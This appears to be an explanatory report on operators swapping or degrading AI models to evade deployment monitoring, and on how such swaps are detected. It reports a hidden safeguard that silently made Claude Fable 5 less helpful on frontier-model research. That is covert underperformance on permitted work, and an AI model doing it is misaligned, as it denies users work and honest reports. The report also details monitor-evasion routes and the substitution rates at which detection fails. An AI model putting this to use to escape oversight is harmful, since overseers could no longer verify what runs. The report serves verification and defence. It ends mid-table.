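# Model substitution as a way round AI deployment monitoring, and its detection and prevention by trusted hardware and operating systems

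## What does it mean to get round AI monitoring by substituting the model?

Model substitution means answering requests to an AI service with a model other than the one the operator claims to run. Researchers have mostly treated it as a consumer problem, in which a customer pays for a large model and gets answers from a small one. It is also a way round safety monitoring. Laws, contracts and company policies require measures such as logging and filtering for a particular AI system, and an operator who answers from a different one can seem to comply without applying those measures to the answers people receive.

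Suppose a company must run a language model, M, with a guardrail, G, and log every request. It handles 1,000,000 requests a day. The developer is the organisation that trained M. The deployer is the company, which runs the system and answers the requests. The verifier checks the deployer's claims, and may be a user, an auditor, a regulator or the developer. A monitor is any component that records, classifies or blocks what the system receives or produces. A guardrail is a monitor that can block or change an input, an answer or a tool call (an instruction from the model that makes another program act, for example by searching the web). M and its monitors make up the monitored system. The wrapper is the software around M that passes requests in and answers out. It may or may not include a monitor.

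The word "provider" has nearly opposite meanings in two literatures. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the company that hosts a model and sells access to it, which is the deployer in the terms above. In the EU AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The Act's deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority. A company that builds M and G into a service under its own name can be both provider and deployer under the Act.

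### Weights, hashes and probabilities

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Quantization stores them at lower precision. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and half that at one byte. The quantized copy therefore needs fewer or cheaper chips, but its answers differ slightly from the original's.

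A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. The log probability is the logarithm of that probability. If M gives a token a probability of 0.50, its log probability is about −0.69, using the natural logarithm. A quantized copy of M might give the same token a probability of 0.48, which is a log probability of about −0.73. The two may still write the same sentence, in which case only the log probabilities differ. Some services return log probabilities to the customer and others don't.

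A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from data of any size. Changing a single weight produces a very different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so a few dozen characters can identify all 810 gigabytes. A signer uses a secret key to produce a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this data. The signed data can still be false, because the company can sign a log entry that names M after some other model has written the answer.

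### Three ways in which monitoring becomes empty

In the simplest case, a different model answers customers' prompts. Cai and colleagues define substitution by comparing P_spec(y | x), the probability that the promised model gives answer y to prompt x, with P_actual(y | x), the probability that the service customers actually use gives that answer. If the deployer is honest, the two are equal for every prompt that customers are likely to send, and if the model has been substituted, they differ for some prompt. The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy, a version fine-tuned on extra data, or a model from another family. The definition also covers a deployer who substitutes a model by mistake.

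Replacing M can make the system less safe even if G keeps checking the substitute's answers. Part of a model's safety lies in its weights, especially in the refusals the developer trained into it, and the developer ran its safety tests on M, not on the substitute. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems while they run, Ansari (2026) similarly distinguishes safeguards inside a model, which retraining can remove, from controls outside it, such as a separate filter, which can survive. Cai and colleagues warn that even quantization or light retraining might unintentionally affect a model's safety.

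Alternatively, M itself answers, but through a wrapper that leaves out G. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act through tools. The answer should be r = g(x, A), where the guardrail g supervises the agent A as it works on the input x. A negligent or malicious operator may instead return an answer that A produced with no guardrail or a modified one. Checking the model doesn't reveal this, because the model is genuine.

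The company can also leave the monitored system as the rules require and send some of its requests to a separate system. An inspector who examines the monitored system will find M, G and a log that appears to be in order.

Each of these corresponds to a claim that a verifier would want to check. *Identity* is the claim that M wrote the answer, *execution* is the claim that G ran on it, and *coverage* is the claim that every request went through the monitored system. Strictly, a system that has lost its model or guardrail is no longer the monitored system, so in the table below coverage means only that no traffic took another route.

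| What the company does with a day's 1,000,000 requests | Identity | Execution | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheaper model answers all of them, and G checks every answer | False | True | True |
| M answers all of them through a wrapper without G | True | False | True |
| M and G handle 900,000, and a separate system handles 100,000 | True for the 900,000 | True for the 900,000 | False |

Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others. Suppose a verifier holds a trusted copy of M and finds that the company's answers match it. If G blocks one request in a thousand, 999,000 of the day's million answers are the same with or without G, and a monitor that only records changes none of them. Comparison with a copy of M alone can even make an honest company look worse than one that has removed G, because the honest company's answers differ from the copy's on the 1,000 requests that G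 blocked, while the other company's answers all match.

A proof of execution does not establish the model's identity either. Jin and colleagues ran their guardrail inside a protected part of a processor. The processor's signed report, known as a remote attestation, lets a user confirm that the published guardrail code handled a given answer. But their agent called GPT-5.1 over the internet through an outside service. The report fixes which service the protected code calls and how, and Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust that service. If the service switched models without changing its interface, every proof would remain valid.

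Coverage differs from the other claims because it concerns requests that may have left no record. Even if the company supplied 900,000 valid proofs, each showing that M wrote the answer and G checked it, the verifier could not tell from them whether the company had received 900,000 requests that day or 1,000,000. The verifier would need a count from another source. Conversely, a proof that all 1,000,000 requests entered one machine would not show what was running on it.

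### Why a deployer would do it

The first motive Cai and colleagues give for substitution is cost. Large models are expensive to run, so a deployer can save money by charging for Llama 3.1 405B but answering with the 70-billion-weight version or a quantized copy. Unofficial resellers of model access have the same incentive, and researchers have audited them for such swaps. An operator may also substitute models to manage load, rerouting requests from a busy version to one with spare capacity.

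Monitoring also takes time. In the ordinary deployment that Jin and colleagues used as a baseline, writing an answer took 2,050 milliseconds on average. A check with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, took 421 milliseconds. A guardrail that checked facts by searching the web took about 16 seconds, eight times as long as writing the answer. With one Llama Guard check per request, the invented company would spend about 117 hours checking each day's traffic. A deployer under commercial pressure therefore has a reason to run fewer checks, even if it means no harm.

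A deployer may also want to do what the monitor prevents. A guardrail refuses some requests that customers would pay to have answered, and a log is evidence that a regulator or court may later want to see. Cai and colleagues discuss only financial and operational motives. Ansari considers a deployer who lies about which model it has deployed or subverts the hardware reports meant to identify the model.

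The company's motive affects how many requests it diverts to another model, and so how hard the substitution is to detect. Using a cheaper model saves significant money only if it answers many requests. If it answers a fifth of them, a random sample of 1,000 requests will contain about 200 that it answered. If the company instead wants to keep 100 sensitive requests a day out of the log, a sample of the same size has roughly a one in ten chance of including any of them. Even that chance assumes the verifier can sample from all the traffic, not only the traffic the company chose to record.

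Not every change of model is deceptive. Suppose the company's terms state that a smaller model, N, answers at busy times, and each response is labelled with the model that wrote it. This is a disclosed fallback, which the customer can accept or refuse. The same rerouting without notice is substitution. Cai and colleagues allow that it may be benign in intent, but argue that it breaks the implicit contract with the user, makes research hard to reproduce and invalidates benchmark results obtained through the service. Disclosure removes the dishonesty but may leave the monitoring gap. If G does not run on N's answers, the busy hours still go unmonitored, though with everyone's knowledge. If the company has a duty to run M, an announced switch can still breach it.

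### Where the duty to monitor comes from

In the European Union, the duty comes from the AI Act and applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education and law enforcement. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions, monitor its operation and cooperate with the authorities. They must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for the same period, with the same limit (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

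Neither Article 12 nor Article 26 requires technical proof of what is running. Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result, but not the model. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* does include model versions among the things that current systems usually record. But the deployer's own software writes that entry, and someone reading the log can't tell from the entry whether it is true.

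The Act comes closer to addressing the model's identity where it states what the logs are for. They must help identify any "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee when it first assessed the system and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Swapping M for another model could well qualify. If it does, the organisation that made the swap must also record the events that would reveal it.

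These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the European Union published in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay covers only the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Other provisions take effect on 2 December 2026, including bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and the end of a grace period for marking synthetic content. A deployer in December 2026 therefore has no duty under Articles 12 or 26 to keep a log, let alone to prove that the log is true.

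The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, the power to order operators to explain their systems, give access to them and retain documents. An operator who supplies false information risks a fine. This power is the closest the amended Act comes to a way of finding out which model is running, but the Office has to decide to use it. The Office supervises only systems whose model and application come from the same company or group, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If the invented company runs another firm's model in a service of its own, outside those platforms and search engines, it generally answers to a national authority instead.

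American state law has moved towards audits, mostly of developers. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary, assesses the developer's internal controls and signs a report. The signature gives the auditor's professional assurance, but the audit section does not require cryptographic evidence from the machines. The rule does not cover companies that deploy models without training any. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but the list does not include a company removing the monitoring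 itself.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) found no counterpart to the Illinois audit duty in California or New York law, and put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CIO Dive reported that Governor Newsom has since signed two California bills, one on independent verification organisations and one creating a state register of AI auditors. According to Senator McNerney's office, the verification law creates a voluntary framework and takes effect on 1 January. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first organisations, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the senator's website. Neither the Illinois audit nor the Californian scheme will be operating yet in December 2026.

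Contracts are another source of the duty. A developer can make access to its model conditional on rules of use and enforce them by cutting the customer off. Ansari compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in May 2026 and describes such terms. Anthropic's policy escalates from slowing a customer's access to suspending and then ending it, while OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. These arrangements depend on what the developer can observe, so they work reasonably well when the deployer sends each request to the developer's servers. When the deployer runs the weights on its own machines, the developer sees nothing unless the deployer reports it. Customers are also responsible for some safeguards from the start, since three of the four companies offer guidance on isolating an agent's tools from the rest of a computer but leave customers to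 build the isolation.

A deployer's own policy is the weakest basis, since the organisation that wrote the rule can also waive it. Law can strengthen such promises. Illinois will require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids them from making materially false statements about their compliance. If such a developer's framework promises a guardrail, a false public claim that the guardrail is running could become an offence, though someone would first have to discover that the claim was false.

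Ansari found that none of the four large commercial companies offered a hardware report of what had produced an answer through its model interface, although cloud operators and chip makers already sold the underlying technology. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms in the survey had some commercial basis in production, but that count assumes a cooperative deployer. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, Ansari rated seventeen of the mechanisms inadequate and the other three partial.

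## How often are models swapped without notice?

Nobody has a reliable figure for AI services as a whole. The most detailed evidence is about unofficial resellers. In an audit of three of them, nearly half the models on sale did not match the names they were sold under. For established companies, the only evidence is individual incidents. Several are known because the company itself described them, and they include software errors and announced policies as well as possible deception.

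### The audit of unofficial resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs". An API lets one program send requests to another. A shadow API is a service that resells access to models such as GPT-5 through its own accounts, without documenting where requests go, and often in countries where the developer does not sell. The researchers excluded services that publish their route to the developer, such as Microsoft's Azure.

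The researchers found the resellers through academic papers. Of the 2,113 papers with code accepted at two 2024 conferences, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of those called at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for the same web addresses, and repeated the search until no new services appeared. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time of writing. These numbers measure how many researchers relied on resellers, not how many received the wrong model.

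Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services for swaps. They chose resellers A, E and H because these were popular and open to the public, and sold a wide range of models. They tested eight models from each, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one reseller). Their main tool, LLMmap, sends an endpoint a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the model on sale. Another three (12.50%) matched the right model, but their answers were more than 1.25 times as far from the reference as those of the official service.

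| Model on sale | Closest match | Reseller | How the match compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A and E | Much smaller open model |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H | Cheap open model |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A | Larger model |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H | Larger model |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | A and E | Newer model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H | Much smaller open model |
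| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A | Earlier version |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A and H | Same family, without the reasoning mode |

Seven of the eleven mismatches point to a cheaper, older or less capable model, which fits a motive of cutting costs. The other four point to a larger or newer one, perhaps because the reseller has spare access to the better model or has stopped maintaining its list of names. Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict how far accuracy fell. Reseller A charged about seven times the official rate for Gemini-2.0-flash, and the official rate for a model sold as GPT-5 whose answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B.

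A very low price does not prove a swap, because a seller who gets access by fraud can afford to supply the real model. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* describes sellers who offer the newest models at a tenth of the official price by using fraudulent methods such as paying with stolen cards or exploiting the free credits on new accounts.

### How far to trust the fingerprints

Zhang and colleagues checked their tools on six endpoints of their own, where they knew which model was answering. Three served the model they claimed to serve, and three served a substitute. LLMmap was right 96% of the time, with false alarms in 3% of trials on the genuine endpoints and missed substitutions in 5% of trials on the others. Model equality testing, a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, was right 88.33% of the time. Its false alarm rate was 4.67%, and it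 missed 18.67% of substitutions.

If all 24 commercial endpoints had served the models they claimed to, a false alarm rate of 3% would have produced fewer than one mismatch on average, not 11, so chance alone can't explain the result. This assumes that the tool works as well on a reseller's service as it did on the researchers' own endpoints, which covered only three claimed models. A reseller may add instructions to each prompt or shorten long inputs, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell such changes apart from outside. The second test broadly supported the first. It found a difference from the official service in 40 of 66 comparisons, though a difference in answers doesn't identify the model that produced them.

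Some of the matches are also more believable than others. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves and compared it with GPT-4o-mini, the model that reseller H claimed to be selling. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% and GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, they scored 3.33% and 14.44%. A customer would hardly have noticed the difference on GPQA but would have noticed it on AIME, where accuracy did fall sharply at reseller H.

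LLMmap matched the GPT-5 endpoints of resellers A and E to GLM-4-9B, a model with nine billion weights, but this match is harder to accept literally. The endpoints' AIME scores were only 2.22 to 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5's, and a model that small should have scored much lower. The endpoints may have used several models, or the true model may have been missing from LLMmap's database, leading it to pick the nearest entry. The answers differed from GPT-5's in some way, but the identity of the substitute is doubtful.

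The largest fall in accuracy was for Gemini-2.5-flash, even though LLMmap's fingerprinting identified the endpoints at all three resellers as that model. On MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing examination, the official model scored 83.82%, while the resellers' versions scored about 37%. On a set of legal questions, the resellers' versions scored 40 to 43 points lower than the official model. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers turned off or sharply reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

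Their own results fit this conjecture poorly. Reduced reasoning should lower accuracy most in competition mathematics, but on AIME the equality test found no difference between the three resellers' Gemini-2.5-flash and the official one. That test misses many real differences, so the conjecture may still be right. Either way, the fall in medical accuracy is evidence of a degraded service, not of a substituted model.

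The resellers' models gave more harmful answers than the official ones in some tests and less harmful answers in others. The researchers sent harmful requests, disguised in several ways to get past a model's refusals, and used a second model to score how harmful the answers were. Under one kind of disguise, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67. Under another, reseller A's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, double the official model's 0.02, but both scores are very low. The largest changes were towards less harmful answers. A lower score is not clearly good news, because the model may be refusing more often or answering less competently. Anyone who tested safety through a reseller in those cases would also have underestimated the risk of the official model.

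Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as evidence, but not proof, of which model is answering. They use the term "deceptive model claim" for an endpoint sold under one name whose answers match another model, and say the term implies nothing about the operator's intent. They do not extend the 45.83% mismatch rate to the 14 services they did not test. The rate varied even among the three they did test, with five mismatches at reseller A, four at H and two at E.

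### Errors and announced switches at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sent some customers' requests to the wrong servers in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. These went to servers configured for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

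The postmortem does not describe a different model answering, so this was a configuration error, not a substitution. Two other faults appeared in the same weeks. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other could remove the most probable next token from consideration. In all three cases customers received answers that differed from those of a correctly run Claude, though Anthropic had not replaced the model. An outsider comparing answers with a reference copy might have detected a change but could not have told whether a bug or a swap caused it. Customers also could not verify Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

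Anthropic was also slow to find the cause. Users began complaining in early August, the company opened an investigation late in the month, and it deployed the routing fix on 4 September. Its regular evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

In June 2026 Anthropic began switching models on purpose. It released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train another model on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, flagged requests in the company's own apps fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user sees a notice of the switch. API customers get a refusal and a reason by default. They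 can opt in to an answer from another model, and the response then records the change. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News*, Anthropic's early figure was that fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback.

When the monitoring classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and this fallback is disclosed. A verifier who checked only that Fable 5 had written every answer would count this working guardrail as a violation. The verifier would need to check that Fable 5 answers every unflagged request, that Opus 4.8 answers every flagged one, and that the record shows each switch.

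The notice was easy to miss in automated testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the text of the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model did each task. In the apps, the conversation stayed on Opus after the flagged request until the user changed it back, according to an explanation from Anthropic quoted by Constellation Research. An evaluator who missed the switch could have published Opus 4.8's results under Fable 5's name, although Anthropic had disclosed the rule.

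The loudest complaints were about a different safeguard, which did not switch models. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Fable 5 would still answer requests to help develop frontier language models, but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". In a further extract, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic lists the possible methods: altering the prompt, steering the model's internal calculations while it ran, or fine-tuning a small number of weights. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

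Whether this was substitution depends on what Anthropic had promised. Cai and colleagues count an undisclosed fine-tuned version as a substitute, and a customer who asked for Fable 5 could reasonably have expected the ordinary model. But Anthropic had described the safeguard in the system card, so it could say that the product included it, even though it hid each use. A random sample of 1,000 requests from all of Anthropic's traffic would have had about a one in four chance of including an affected request. An auditor sending ordinary questions from a single account would probably never have triggered the safeguard.

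Researchers objected within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company, and that Anthropic apologised the next day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, with fewer false alarms, and Anthropic could release it sooner. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made flagged requests of this kind fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 as well. The security argument for hiding a monitor's actions is real, but a user can't distinguish a hidden safeguard from a bad answer or a cheaper model.

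### A test version and an accusation

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high rank on LMArena, a site where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. The ranked entry, which had come second, was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta's announcement did call it an experimental chat version, but LMArena responded that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and changed its own rules. When LMArena added the released version, it came 32nd.

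No customer's request went to the wrong model here, and Meta had disclosed the difference, though not prominently. Such a difference would matter more in a safety test, because an audit of one version provides little evidence about another version that the company deploys under nearly the same name.

In September 2026, Anthropic made the most serious accusation against established companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the chatbot Kimi, of answering some of its users' questions with Claude. According to the summary in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), Moonshot allegedly forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, mostly to Claude's Opus models, and showed the answers to its own users. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot kept some of the exchanges to train its models,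 and that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, forwarded the requests of selected users. The forwarded material included internal company code and working passwords.

These remain allegations by a competitor. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to an inquiry sent outside office hours. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* notes that China's commerce ministry had earlier rejected American claims that Chinese companies train their models on answers from American models. The Insider, following Bloomberg, also writes that Moonshot forwarded requests without telling users, but 林 reports that Anthropic said it did not know whether users were aware. If Moonshot did tell its users, the forwarding was not substitution, though it may have broken other rules.

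If the allegation is true, the substitute may have been better than the model it replaced. The harm would then be that users' confidential material reached a company they had not chosen, and that false accounts hid from Anthropic who was sending the requests. The rate of substitution cannot be calculated from the number of forwarded requests alone, because Kimi's total traffic is not included.

### Swaps made to escape a monitor

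No deployer in these cases is confirmed to have swapped models to escape a monitor it had a duty to run. The resellers had a financial motive, Meta wanted a high ranking, and Anthropic's cases involved bugs and its own safety rules. Moonshot and DeepSeek are accused of using a rival's model for answers and training data.

The methods that exposed these cases would work less well against an operator trying to avoid a monitor. Zhang and colleagues could buy access to the official GPT-5 and compare it with the resellers' version, but an outsider often has no official copy of a company's own monitored system to compare with. The requests that matter may also come from customers who don't want to report the swap. The AI Act's logging rules, which are not yet in force, give European regulators no reason to look for swaps.

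Such a swap could also be very small. The hypothetical company that keeps 100 requests a day out of its log diverts 0.01% of its traffic. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to affect three times that share, and critics learned of the safeguard because Anthropic had described it in the system card.

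## Can substitution be detected from a system's answers alone?

Substitution can often be detected from answers alone if the substitute differs clearly from the claimed model and answers at least a tenth of the requests. In the most recent published trials, 200 requests were usually enough to detect a substitute at that rate, although one model closely related to the claimed model went undetected. Copies of the claimed model stored at slightly lower precision are harder to detect. A substitute that answers one request in ten thousand will probably not answer any of the sampled requests. These tests also cannot check a monitor that leaves the answers unchanged.

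### The null hypothesis and the two errors

The verifier sends prompts to the service and compares the answers with those of a reference model, a trusted copy of the claimed model. If the weights are public, the verifier can run the copy itself. If the model is closed, the verifier has to use the developer's own service as the reference. The null hypothesis is that the answers come from the claimed model's distribution, P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x), which is the condition Cai and colleagues set for an honest deployer.

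The comparison has to be statistical because a language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, so an honest service can give different answers to the same prompt. Removing the randomness does not make exact comparison work. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with every system set to choose the most probable token. The services' outputs never matched the local ones exactly, probably because the services use different software and arithmetic on graphics chips is not perfectly repeatable.

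A test can flag an honest deployer (a false alarm) or pass a dishonest one (a miss). The verifier sets a limit on the rate of false alarms, usually 5%. The test's power is the probability that it flags a deployer who is substituting. A test that flagged 5% of deployers at random would have a power of 5%, so a test with a power near 5% does little better than chance.

Suppose the company from the earlier example answers 10% of its requests, chosen at random, with the smaller model N instead of M. An auditor who sends 200 requests will get about 20 answers from N, and the chance of getting none is 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion. If N answers 1% of requests, the auditor will get two answers from N on average, and the chance of getting none is 13%. At rates down to about 1%, the auditor will therefore probably get some answers from N, but they will be hard to recognise because N will often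 write something that M could easily have written.

### Fingerprints

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked four models and their 8-bit copies what they were, 500 times each. The answers gave at most a family name and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. Under 5% of answers to direct questions about size or precision were correct. A system prompt (instructions that the deployer places before the user's prompt) could also make models from other families claim to be Llama.

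Exam scores are not much better at revealing a lower-precision copy. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit copy 77.84%. Gemma-2-9B scored 71.86%, and its 8-bit copy scored very slightly higher. A low score can also have an innocent cause, such as a high temperature setting, which makes the choice of each token more random. If the deployer does not disclose the temperature, the verifier can't tell whether that setting or a substituted model lowered the score.

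Other fingerprints depend on style. Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that LLMmap, the main tool in the audit of unofficial resellers, can tell 42 model versions apart with eight specially designed questions. Classifiers trained on ordinary answers have distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of one series with 80% accuracy. Cai and colleagues trained the same type of classifier to separate four models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 samples from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.70% to 51.65%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

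Bruckner's own method needs only one word per answer. Language models asked for a random number between 1 and 100 give answers that are far from random. Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner put ten such questions, about numbers, letters, colours, animals, cities and coin flips, in four languages to 165 models sold through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. A model's fingerprint is the set of its 40 answer distributions, one for each combination of question and language.

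Bruckner compared fingerprints using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The median divergence was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers to a question and 0.489 between different models. The verifier chooses a cut-off and rejects any endpoint whose average divergence from the reference exceeds it. When the cut-off was set so that false alarms and misses were equally common, both rates were 7.3% with all 40 combinations and 10.6% with eight combinations and about 120 requests. The whole study used 326,047 responses and cost $34.44.

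An error rate of 7.3% is low enough for choosing which endpoints to investigate, but too high to prove that a particular endpoint serves the wrong model. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 endpoints, of which 50 serve the wrong model. The test will flag about 46 of those 50 and about 69 of the other 950, so most of the flagged endpoints will be serving the right model.

Bruckner's trials also compared only whole models with each other. It would be harder to tell a model from a mixture of itself and a substitute. The trials left out models that always reason before they answer, including many of the strongest current models, because the word such a model gives as its answer does not come directly from one pass through its weights.

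Two endpoints can match closely because a company has legitimately built its product on an open model and renamed it. Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as its own flagship model, was as close to an open Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are. If the vendor did build it on Qwen, that would be a branding decision and would not mean that the vendor had secretly switched models.

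### Comparing whole distributions

Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced model equality testing in 2024. Bruckner reports that they examined 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models and found 11 whose answers did not fit the published weights. Their test measures how far apart two sets of answers are, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

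Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference model, whose distribution is P, and y and y′ are two answers from the service, whose distribution is Q. E is the average over many such pairs. The kernel k measures how similar two answers are. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which both have the same token. If P and Q are equal, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from the same source, and the formula gives zero.

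For example, suppose M answers a question with "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10% of the time, and N gives each answer half the time. Two answers from M match with probability 0.82, two from N match with probability 0.50, and an answer from M matches one from N with probability 0.50. The squared discrepancy is 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32.

The verifier has only a sample of answers, so the discrepancy will rarely be exactly zero even for an honest service. A permutation test shows whether it is larger than chance would produce. The verifier pools the two sets of answers, divides them again at random and recalculates the discrepancy, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a value as large as the original, the verifier rejects the null hypothesis.

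This signal weakens quickly as the substitute's share of requests falls, because the squared discrepancy is proportional to the square of that share. If N answers only 20% of the requests in the example, the service answers "red" 82% of the time and the squared discrepancy drops from 0.32 to 0.0128, which is 4% of its value under full substitution. At a 10% share, it would be 1%.

Cai and colleagues saw a similar loss in practice. They mixed answers from 70-billion-weight models with answers from 8-bit copies of those models, using 25 prompts and up to 50 tokens per answer. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than chance. For smaller models, the power was usually close to 5% even when every answer came from the copy.

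A rank-based test makes better use of a limited number of requests. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent each of 100 prompts once to the service and 100 times to their own reference model. For each token in an answer, they found its position in the reference model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely. They scored the answer by the average logarithm of these positions, then ranked the service's answer among the 100 reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

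If the service runs the claimed model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. If a substitute chooses words that the claimed model considers unlikely, the ranks crowd towards one end. Zhu and colleagues measured the departure from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts, and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. With 100 prompts, the smallest rank should be near 0.005, the next near 0.015, and so on. The sum grows as the ranks move away from those values.

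The table gives the power of the two tests, averaged over substitution rates from 0 to 100%. Each audit sent 100 requests to the service. A test that raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

| What replaced the claimed model | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B | 0.392 | 0.214 |
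| 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| 8-bit copy of Mistral-7B | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| 8-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B or Gemma-2-9B with a hidden jailbreaking prompt | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

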